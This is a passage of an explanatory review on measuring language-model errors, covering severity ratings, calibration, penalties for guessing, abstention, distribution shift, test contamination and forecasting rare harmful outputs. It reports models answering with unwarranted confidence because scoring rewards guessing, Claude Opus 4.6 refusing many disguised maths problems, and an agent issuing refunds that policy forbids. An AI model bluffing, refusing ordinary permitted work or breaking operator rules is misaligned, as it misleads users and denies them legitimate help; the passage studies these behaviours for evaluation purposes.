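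Direct counts of severe errors are better evidence. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B had similar error rates, 61% and 59%, but the AI judges gave a severity of 3 or more to about 39 in 4,000 answers from Llama and 13 in 4,000 from Qwen. Wang compared these counts for every pair of models with similar error rates, and 58 pairs still differed after a correction for the number of comparisons. Models with similar error rates do seem to differ in how severe their errors are, though these counts rely on the AI judges.

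The judges often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single judge's score was 0.37, and averaging two judges raised it to 0.55. The judges also exaggerated how bad the mistakes were. A human reviewer checked 340 answers that the judges had rated 2.0 and considered a third of them correct or almost correct. The rate of exaggeration ranged from 15% to 55% across models, which could create false differences in severity between them.

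Two of Wang's three planned robustness checks failed. In both, the ranking of models by slope had to keep a correlation of at least 0.85 with the original ranking. When the nine severity levels were merged, the correlation fell to 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. Correcting for the judges' exaggeration gave a correlation of 0.847, just below the threshold.

Wang also tried to predict severe errors from milder ones. If the slope were a stable property of a model, evaluators could fit it to the mostly mild errors on easy questions and use it to estimate the number of severe errors on hard questions. The correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.44, well below the target of 0.75. Four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low. Evaluators therefore still have to look for severe errors directly to find out how often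 a model makes them.

The study also reports that people classed 39% of high-severity errors as fabrications, but none of the low-severity ones. This difference is partly a result of the severity scale, which reserves its top two levels for fabrications. A wrong drug dose copied from an outdated source could hurt someone more than an invented book title, but it would get a lower rating on this scale.

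### Severity depends on who uses the answer

The same mistake can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, notes that a punctuation error may be critical in a sensitive passage and have no significant effect elsewhere. Freitag and colleagues left "critical" out of their severity scale because the definition of a critical error often depends on context.

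Evaluators can deal with part of this problem by naming a user and a purpose before they rate anything, as Wu and colleagues did when they told doctors to consider only medical harm to the patient. Other users can then apply their own weights to the published counts. But new weights don't help users who would put an error on a different severity level, so evaluators should also publish the errors themselves for others to rate again. For agents, which act as well as answer, the ratings also need to cover breaking rules, such as issuing a refund that company policy forbids.

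The damage also depends on whether someone checks the output. The risk formula can include this:

risk per answer = probability of a mistake × chance that nobody catches it × severity

When models make several kinds of mistake, evaluators do the calculation for each kind and add the results. If a critical error has a weight of 25, Model B has 58 points, 8 from minor errors and 50 from critical ones, and Model A has 40. If a reviewer catches more than 36% of Model B's critical errors but none of either model's minor errors, Model B becomes the safer choice. At exactly 36%, the two models tie, because 8 + 50 × 0.64 = 40.

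Evaluators need to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, since reviewers may miss the ones that matter. Omissions are especially hard to spot because everything on the page can be correct. A doctor who checks each recommendation in a plan may never notice that an urgent test is missing. Evaluators should therefore report severity for a user who follows the answer without checking it and, if they have tested the system with reviewers, for a user who has one.

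### Experts disagree about severity

In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), three professional linguists independently marked the errors in 600 translations from English to Russian. On average, one linguist found 47% of the errors that another had marked, and 65% of those the other had rated severe. A linguist only had to mark the same place to count as finding an error, so agreement on severity was even lower.

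High agreement figures can also hide differences between ratings. In NOHARM, the doctors' ratings agreed for 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, but three ratings counted as agreeing if they were no more than two points apart. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 met this standard even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. Under a stricter standard that allowed a difference of about one point, the figure was 84%.

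Averaging the ratings of several people reduces the noise. When three people rated 519 of the ERRORQUAKE answers, reliability was 0.66 for one person's ratings and 0.85 for the average of all three. Lommel and colleagues add that linguists who disagree about single sentences tend to agree on larger samples, and they advise against scoring single sentences.

Adding more raters doesn't help when they all share a bias, which is a particular concern with AI judges. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared ratings of several types of factual error. When people could see the image as well as the text, they scored a wrong colour about 20 points lower than the baseline error type, while GPT-4o scored it 2 points higher than the baseline. Evaluators should compare AI judges with people on the same kind of error before using them.

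### Averages can bury rare disasters

In the opening example, a weight of 10 for critical errors makes Model B look better, with 28 points to Model A's 40. If one of Model B's two critical errors would have killed a patient, many people would reject the calculation, because no number of spelling mistakes is as bad as a death. A larger weight doesn't answer this objection, since enough minor errors can still outweigh a critical one.

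Evaluators should treat the worst errors separately instead of averaging them with the rest. The FMEA rule does this by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its other scores are. NOHARM reports the share of cases with potential for severe harm separately from its weighted score, so that many good recommendations can't mask a severe error. Evaluators can also print each of the worst answers in full and explain what would have happened if someone had followed it, so that readers can judge whether "critical" is the right word.

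Separate reporting also shows that a test of this size provides too little evidence about the worst errors to establish which model is safer. Model B's two critical errors in 1,000 answers give a 95% Wilson interval from about 0.5 to 7.3 per 1,000. With a weight of 25 per critical error, its risk could be anywhere from about 22 to 190 points, even if its rate of minor errors were known exactly. Model A made no critical errors, but by the rule of three it could still make up to three per 1,000, which would raise its risk from 40 points to 115.

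Evaluators can find more of the severe errors by searching for them, for example with questions about drug doses or legal deadlines. The search shows what the worst errors look like and gives developers specific errors to fix. But its results need a separate table, because questions chosen to provoke severe errors can't show how often those errors happen in ordinary use.

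## Can anyone tell beforehand when the model will be wrong?

Reviewers catch more mistakes when they know where to look. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 200. If the wrong answers look like all the others, the reviewer can only check at random, and will find about 20 and miss about 80. If all 100 are among the model's 200 least confident answers, the reviewer can find every one. The error rate is 10% in both cases, but a predictable mistake does less harm because users can send the question to a person or a better tool before anyone acts on the answer.

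*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and declines to answer or asks for human review.

### Calibration and discrimination

The easiest way to get a warning is to ask the model for its confidence in each answer, as a percentage. A model has good calibration if it is right as often as its confidence implies, for example on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. It has good discrimination if it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

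To measure calibration error, evaluators sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, such as 80–89% and 90–100%. In each band they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If band 1 has n₁ of the N answers, with average confidence c₁ and accuracy a₁, and so on, then:

calibration error = (n₁/N) × |c₁ − a₁| + (n₂/N) × |c₂ − a₂| + …

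Discrimination, also called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

The Brier score depends on both properties. If p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

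Brier score = average of (p − y)² over all answers

A perfect score is 0, and a model that always says 50% gets 0.25. Here are two models that answer the same ten questions:

| Answers | Result | Model G's confidence | Model H's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Right | 80% each | 99% each |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | 80% each | 90% each |

Model G is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every answer 80% confidence and 80% of its answers are right. But since its confidence never varies, its discrimination is 0.5, and a reviewer can't tell which two answers to check. Model H is overconfident, with an average confidence of 97.2% and a calibration error of 17.2 points. Yet its discrimination is 1, and a reviewer who checks every answer below 95% confidence will find both mistakes.

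The Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.160 for Model G and 0.162 for Model H, so evaluators should publish calibration and discrimination separately. Overconfidence is easier to correct than poor discrimination. With enough graded answers, evaluators can measure how often Model H is right when its stated confidence is 90% and replace the 90% with that figure. The same correction doesn't help Model G, because it assigns 80% confidence to every answer.

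### How well models know their own limits

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each problem and then tried to solve them. The researchers excluded 13 problems that were badly stated or that someone had already solved. The model's probabilities for the other 87 implied about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every problem a probability of 50%.

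The probabilities were still somewhat useful for choosing problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Its discrimination was 0.71, but with only nine successes, a rough 95% interval is 0.5 to 0.9. Some of the solved problems were also closely related, which further weakens the evidence.

GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to Model G's pattern when telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, but it was only 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Matching averages also don't establish good calibration, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others.

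More accurate models aren't always better at judging their own answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a random guesser who states the true odds of being right. Agents that search for answers are often overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that they routinely claim 90% to 100% confidence.

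### Overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known evidence of overconfidence comes from the launch of Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right with a calibration error of 89%, while OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% right with a calibration error of 83%. The exam's version of calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

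Some of this overconfidence arose because the organisers rejected questions that leading models could answer. Suppose a model is 90% confident on each of 100 candidate questions and gets 90 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the organisers keep only the ten it missed, the model will score 0% on the test with 90% confidence. The effect is strongest for the models that the organisers used to filter the questions and should be weaker for later ones.

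Later models had lower calibration errors, but progress was uneven. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower calibration errors for these two models than for their predecessors. By August 2025, the lowest calibration error on the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was 34%, for a model with an accuracy of 20%. Scale AI's figures for February 2026, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, put the calibration error of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50%, GPT-5 Pro at 49% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 46%. All three errors were higher than the lowest from August 2025, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy had reached 46%.

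Faulty questions and answer keys also raise these figures. After Zhai and colleagues revised the exam, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. By late 2026, the highest accuracy on the original exam in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* was 61.4%, for Claude Opus 5.5. This leaderboard doesn't include calibration error.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

A model may answer even when there is some internal sign that its answer is uncertain, because most tests reward it for doing so. If "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) argue that this rule encourages models to give confident answers when they are uncertain, since developers train and select models for high scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no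 credit for "I don't know".

They propose a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, evaluators set t = L/(1 + L), which rearranges to:

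L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 0.75, a model with an 80% chance of being right would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. With a 70% chance, it would average −0.2 points, so it should decline.

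A penalty can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows below apply different penalties to those results:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
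| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher if the penalty for each wrong answer is above about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 or 3 points, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues tested whether penalties would encourage developers to reduce guessing. They had models answer each question twice and decline if they judged the two answers inconsistent. On SimpleQA, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who wanted a high score would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the method raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The method also lowered accuracy but raised the penalized score for GPT-5, Grok 4 and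 Claude Opus 4.5.

All four models also scored higher with the method under a hidden penalty of 1, so evaluators could remove the reward for guessing without changing the questions. Without the method, the models scored 0.03 to 0.20 higher when the question stated the penalty than when the penalty was hidden. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the method, because they didn't decline to answer often enough, although they declined more often as the penalty rose.

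### A test that penalises wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 64% for Grok 4. This share is the test's hallucination rate.

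Scores have since risen a lot. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so comparing these scores with those from 2025 understates the progress.

Fable 5.2's two figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that it declined or only partly answered about 9% of the questions. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 57%, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest, at 4%. Fable 5.2's high net score comes mainly from its large share of correct answers. With a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, so a user for whom mistakes are that harmful would need the model to decline more often.

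The hallucination rate is misleading without the accuracy, because a model can achieve a very low rate by declining to answer almost every question. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

### Do penalties make models more careful?

A model can follow the rule only if it has a good estimate of its chances of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale and points out that an incentive doesn't provide that estimate. A model that wrongly estimates its chance at 95% will answer even when the penalty is 9.

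Some models also barely respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points instead of raising it. The threshold had little effect even when the models were given the probability that their answer was correct.

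The four models in the SimpleQA experiment declined more often as the threshold rose, so these results don't show that the largest models ignore penalties. But they do show that a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is weighing its chances of being right. Evaluators should test several thresholds and check whether the model declines more questions at the higher ones.

Training may work better than instructions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining during training reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. But a model that Moon trained to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and only 17% at an unfamiliar threshold of 0.3. It should have answered more at the lower threshold.

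No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They also acknowledge that users seldom state a threshold, and that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" has no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess".

### Predicting failures from outside the model

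Evaluators can also apply the threshold themselves instead of relying on the model. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct. Moon used graded answers to convert the probability the model gave to "correct" into a realistic chance of being right, and counted only answers above the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Moon's filter scored higher overall because it kept many more right answers.

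The filter depends on graded answers to similar questions. When Moon fitted it to one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the result at a threshold of 0.75 was worse than declining every question.

A separate predictor can give a warning before the model answers. Researchers train it on item-level results to learn which features of a question tend to go with failure. Saban's forecast, which used the failures of the most similar other model, is a simple version. However, it predicted weaknesses on groups of items, and users usually want to know about a single question.

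In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) tried to predict results on individual questions. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, each for a demand a question can make, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge, and had a language model rate each question on every scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a reasoning ability of 3 will therefore probably pass a question that demands level 2 reasoning and fail one that demands level 4, if the questions demand little else.

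In tests on 15 language models and 63 tasks, a predictor that used the ratings was more accurate than predictors trained on the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The ratings also suggest why a model might fail, which helps a user decide what to do about it.

Broad ratings may be less useful for predicting the scattered mistakes of the strongest models. In Humanity's First Exam, these models often failed just one of four similar prompts. Such prompts would probably get similar ratings, so a predictor based on them would struggle to identify the one the model will fail.

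Failures are also harder to predict when they are rare. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a predictor flags 90% of the failures but also 10% of the questions the model gets right. It flags 18 failures and 98 right answers, so about five in six warnings are false alarms. The predictor is still useful if a reviewer can check 116 answers but not 1,000, though its warnings would be a poor reason to block answers automatically.

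### Can people foresee the failures?

Most users have no predictor, so they rely on their own sense of what is difficult. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested how well this works (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Nature, 2024). They compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions. They also asked people how hard the questions were and whether the models' answers were correct.

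The models did better on questions that people found easy, so human expectations were partly right. But users could not safely trust the answers at any level of difficulty, because even on easy questions the models made mistakes or people failed to notice them. When they couldn't answer a question, newer models more often gave a plausible wrong answer, whereas older models often avoided the question. On difficult questions, people frequently accepted these wrong answers.

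The newest model in that study was GPT-4, so the study's error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Humanity's First Exam partly repeats the test with current models. It found that the order of difficulty for models was the reverse of the order for people, which suggests that human expectations have become an even worse guide to when a model will be wrong.

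## Do error rates hold when the inputs change?

A model with a 3% error rate on a test may have a different error rate on a company's own requests, which may differ greatly from the test inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs that developers used to train or test a model and those it receives in use. It can change the overall error rate because the mix of tasks changes, even if the model stays equally good at each one, or because the inputs within a task become easier or harder for the model.

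### A different mix of tasks

Suppose a model gets 2% of common tasks wrong and 20% of rare ones. If 90% of requests are common tasks, then:

total error rate = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

If new users send equal numbers of common and rare tasks, the total error rate becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. This is almost triple the earlier rate, although the model does each task as well as before.

Users can correct for a different mix of tasks if evaluators publish an error rate for each task. A clinic, for example, can multiply each task's rate by that task's share of its own requests and add the results, which it can't do with only the overall 3.8%.

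The correction assumes that each task's error rate will be the same for the new users. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide a shift into a part that evaluators can observe and a part they can't, and note that established adjustments address only the observable part. The clinic can count its rare tasks, but it may not notice that its patients have more complicated problems than those in the test. If that raises the error rate on rare tasks to 30%, the overall error rate will be 16% instead of the forecast 11%. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate a worst case that depends on how strong the unmeasured differences might be.

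### New inputs within a task

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in real use. In one, the task is to detect tumours in images of lymph-node tissue from people with breast cancer. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and a model's accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the hospitals in its training data but 70.3% on images from another hospital.

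New inputs can also lower accuracy simply because they are harder. In another task, a model has to find heads of wheat in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out even for a model trained on images from those regions. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on images from both continents and also tested it on North American images. It scored 63.3%, while the model trained only on European images scored 49.6%, so unfamiliarity accounted for about 14 points.

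Drops of this size may not be typical, because the researchers chose datasets with large drops. They left out several others, including one of Yelp reviews, in which changing the users or dates made little difference.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar data. They trained more than 3,000 models. In one comparison, 1,060 models sorted small photographs into ten categories, first on the standard test and then on a new test that other researchers had built in almost the same way. Once both accuracies were rescaled, the results lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.995). Accuracy differed between the two tests, but evaluators can use the line to forecast a new model's error rate on the second test from its result on the first.

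The tumour task was an exception. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with higher scores on familiar data do worse on new data. Evaluators therefore need to test several models on the new inputs before they rely on this relationship.

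### When nobody knows the training data

In those studies the researchers chose the training data, so they knew which hospital was new. Outsiders rarely know what data a large language model was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, yet fail when the user's goals or the form of the interaction change.

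*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typing errors, so any typing error in the test is new to the model. Outside evaluators can't control what a commercial model is trained on, so they alter old questions, write new ones, choose questions newer than the training data, use unfamiliar rules or formats, or sample real requests.

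A model's score may drop on altered or new questions because it had memorised some of the old ones. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 10 of 100 test questions and can solve 80% of all others. It will score 82% on the old test and 80% on an equally hard new one. The drop occurs because memorisation raised the old score, so 80% is the better guide to how the model will do on other new questions.

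### Altering old questions

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, into templates. They generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range of scores on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. In a separate test, adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

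The effect of new names and numbers is less certain than it first appeared. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, using an analysis that accounted for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the original problems, which makes the arithmetic harder. After adjusting for this, the change remained significant in only four models.

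The count of 21 out of 25 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every model was tested on the same 100 originals. If those were by chance slightly easier than their variants, almost every model would appear to get worse.

But a nonsignificant result doesn't prove there was no drop. At 85% accuracy, a score on 100 problems has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a real drop of two or three points would be hard to detect. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops.

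Researchers have altered questions in other fields too, as in NOHARM's medical cases and the prompt families of Humanity's First Exam.

### Writing new questions

New questions avoid some of these problems, provided they are as hard as the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from AI. They checked its difficulty in several ways. People asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Other people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones.

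Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests they had partly memorised the test. But a model that had memorised some answers could still solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of them.

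The leading models of 2024 did about equally well on the old and new tests. They may not have seen the old problems in training, or they may have seen them but still been able to solve new ones. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because Mistral's largest model was the company's only model that did not score lower on the new test. It seems unlikely that Mistral had removed the old test from the training data of that model alone.

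A cheaper option is to use questions published after a model's training data ends, such as those in a new exam. The model can't have memorised the exact questions, though it may have seen older ones that are almost the same. A lower score than on an older exam could also mean that the new exam is harder, so evaluators need to know how people did on both.

A published test can soon end up in a model's training data. GSM-Symbolic came out in October 2024, and the training data for Claude Haiku 4.5 runs to February 2025. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) points out that the model may therefore have done well on the variants because it had already seen them. Zhang and colleagues initially kept their problems private to avoid this.

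### Unfamiliar rules and formats

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks that models could already do. One was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9. GPT-4 was right 98.2% of the time in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

The researchers also checked that the model understood the new rule by asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so misunderstanding the notation explains only part of the drop. It added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 (60.2% and 74.0%) than in base 9, which is less common. This suggests that its accuracy depended on both a general method of adding and how often it had seen each base in training.

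Adding in base 9 may also be harder in itself, and few people would do it well without practice. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 88.4%. The original 38.6% was therefore a fair estimate of its accuracy without examples, but a poor estimate of its accuracy with them.

A test can also change a problem's format without changing the problem itself. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and altered their format in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word or mixing two problems together. The prompt included the decoding rule whenever one was needed. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two smaller open-weight models.

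Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mainly because it refused many of the disguised problems, so the drop is not evidence that the model became worse at mathematics. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

Some of the other failures may come from the limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer, which a model could use up decoding the text.

### Which drops have shrunk

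Irrelevant information seems to reduce accuracy less than it did in 2024. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic again and found that distracting context made accuracy collapse in only one model, GPT-4o mini. The newer models in the study included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts differed from those used in 2024, so the comparison is rough.

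The best models also perform well on unusual formats, as the 3% drop for GPT-5.4 shows. Even in 2024, the leading models had no clear drop on newly written school problems. The results for changed rules come from GPT-4 and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

Leading models still score lower on some altered olympiad problems than on the originals, and *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples. One type of alteration uses expert knowledge of mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions. These are chosen examples, so they show that the weakness exists but not how often an ordinary rewording would trigger it.

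A small drop in accuracy can be a large relative increase in errors. If accuracy falls from 97% to 94%, the model makes twice as many mistakes. Evaluators should publish the error rates before and after the inputs change, as well as the difference in accuracy.

### Sampling real requests

Developers can avoid guessing which input changes matter by running the model on a random sample of real user requests and having graders judge the answers. The resulting error rate applies to future use only if future requests resemble the sample and the graders can recognise mistakes without an answer key.

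*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares requests from different periods and places, using WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. It measures similarity with MAUVE, a score that is near 1 for very similar sets of requests and near 0 for very different ones. The score averaged 0.54 for requests from different periods and 0.05 for requests from different places. A sample of requests from California might therefore not represent requests from Tokyo well, though a few heavy users in each place may have exaggerated the difference.

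Seegmiller and Preum also trained small models on requests from one period, place or group of users, and tested them on requests from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on requests like those in the test, and judged the second model's answers better in 73% of comparisons on average. Seegmiller and Preum call this a "73% average loss" in performance, but it doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 73%, because a slightly better answer counts as much as a far better one. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, so the result provides little evidence of how much a large general model's error rate would change.

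Requests can also change because of the model itself. Users learn which prompts work, and they try harder tasks when a new model is more capable. Developers therefore need to sample new requests regularly. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability is valid only while the users, inputs and tools stay essentially the same.

The second condition, accurate grading, matters most when mistakes are rare. Suppose an AI grader flags 80% of wrong answers but also 5% of right ones. If the true error rate is 2%, it will flag 6.5% of all answers, most of them correct. Developers can adjust for this if people have checked some of the grader's decisions:

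error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of mistakes caught − false alarm rate)

Here that is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 2%. But the result is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the developers measured it as 4% instead of 5%, they would get an error rate of 3.3%, so they need people to check many answers.

### Forecasting rare failures

A sample of a few thousand requests will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million, yet a popular model may receive billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from small tests. A prompt that gets a safe answer today might get a dangerous one in one run out of 1,000. By measuring that probability for every prompt in a test, evaluators learn something even if no dangerous answer appears in a single run of each. The method has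 four steps:

1. Estimate each prompt's failure probability, p, from repeated runs or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of the number of prompts.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

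Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% have a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 0.1% have one of at least 0.1%. For simplicity, the line below passes through just these two points:

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
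| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Developers may also want the chance that at least one answer is harmful. If the n prompts have failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and each prompt runs once, then:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even if no single prompt is likely to fail. If 100,000 prompts each fail independently with a probability of 1 in 100,000, running each prompt once gives a 63% chance of at least one failure.

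Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 2% would count as a success if the true value were anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

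Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller test used repeated runs and counted any answer that contained a key word. In that test, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would fail in more than half of its runs.

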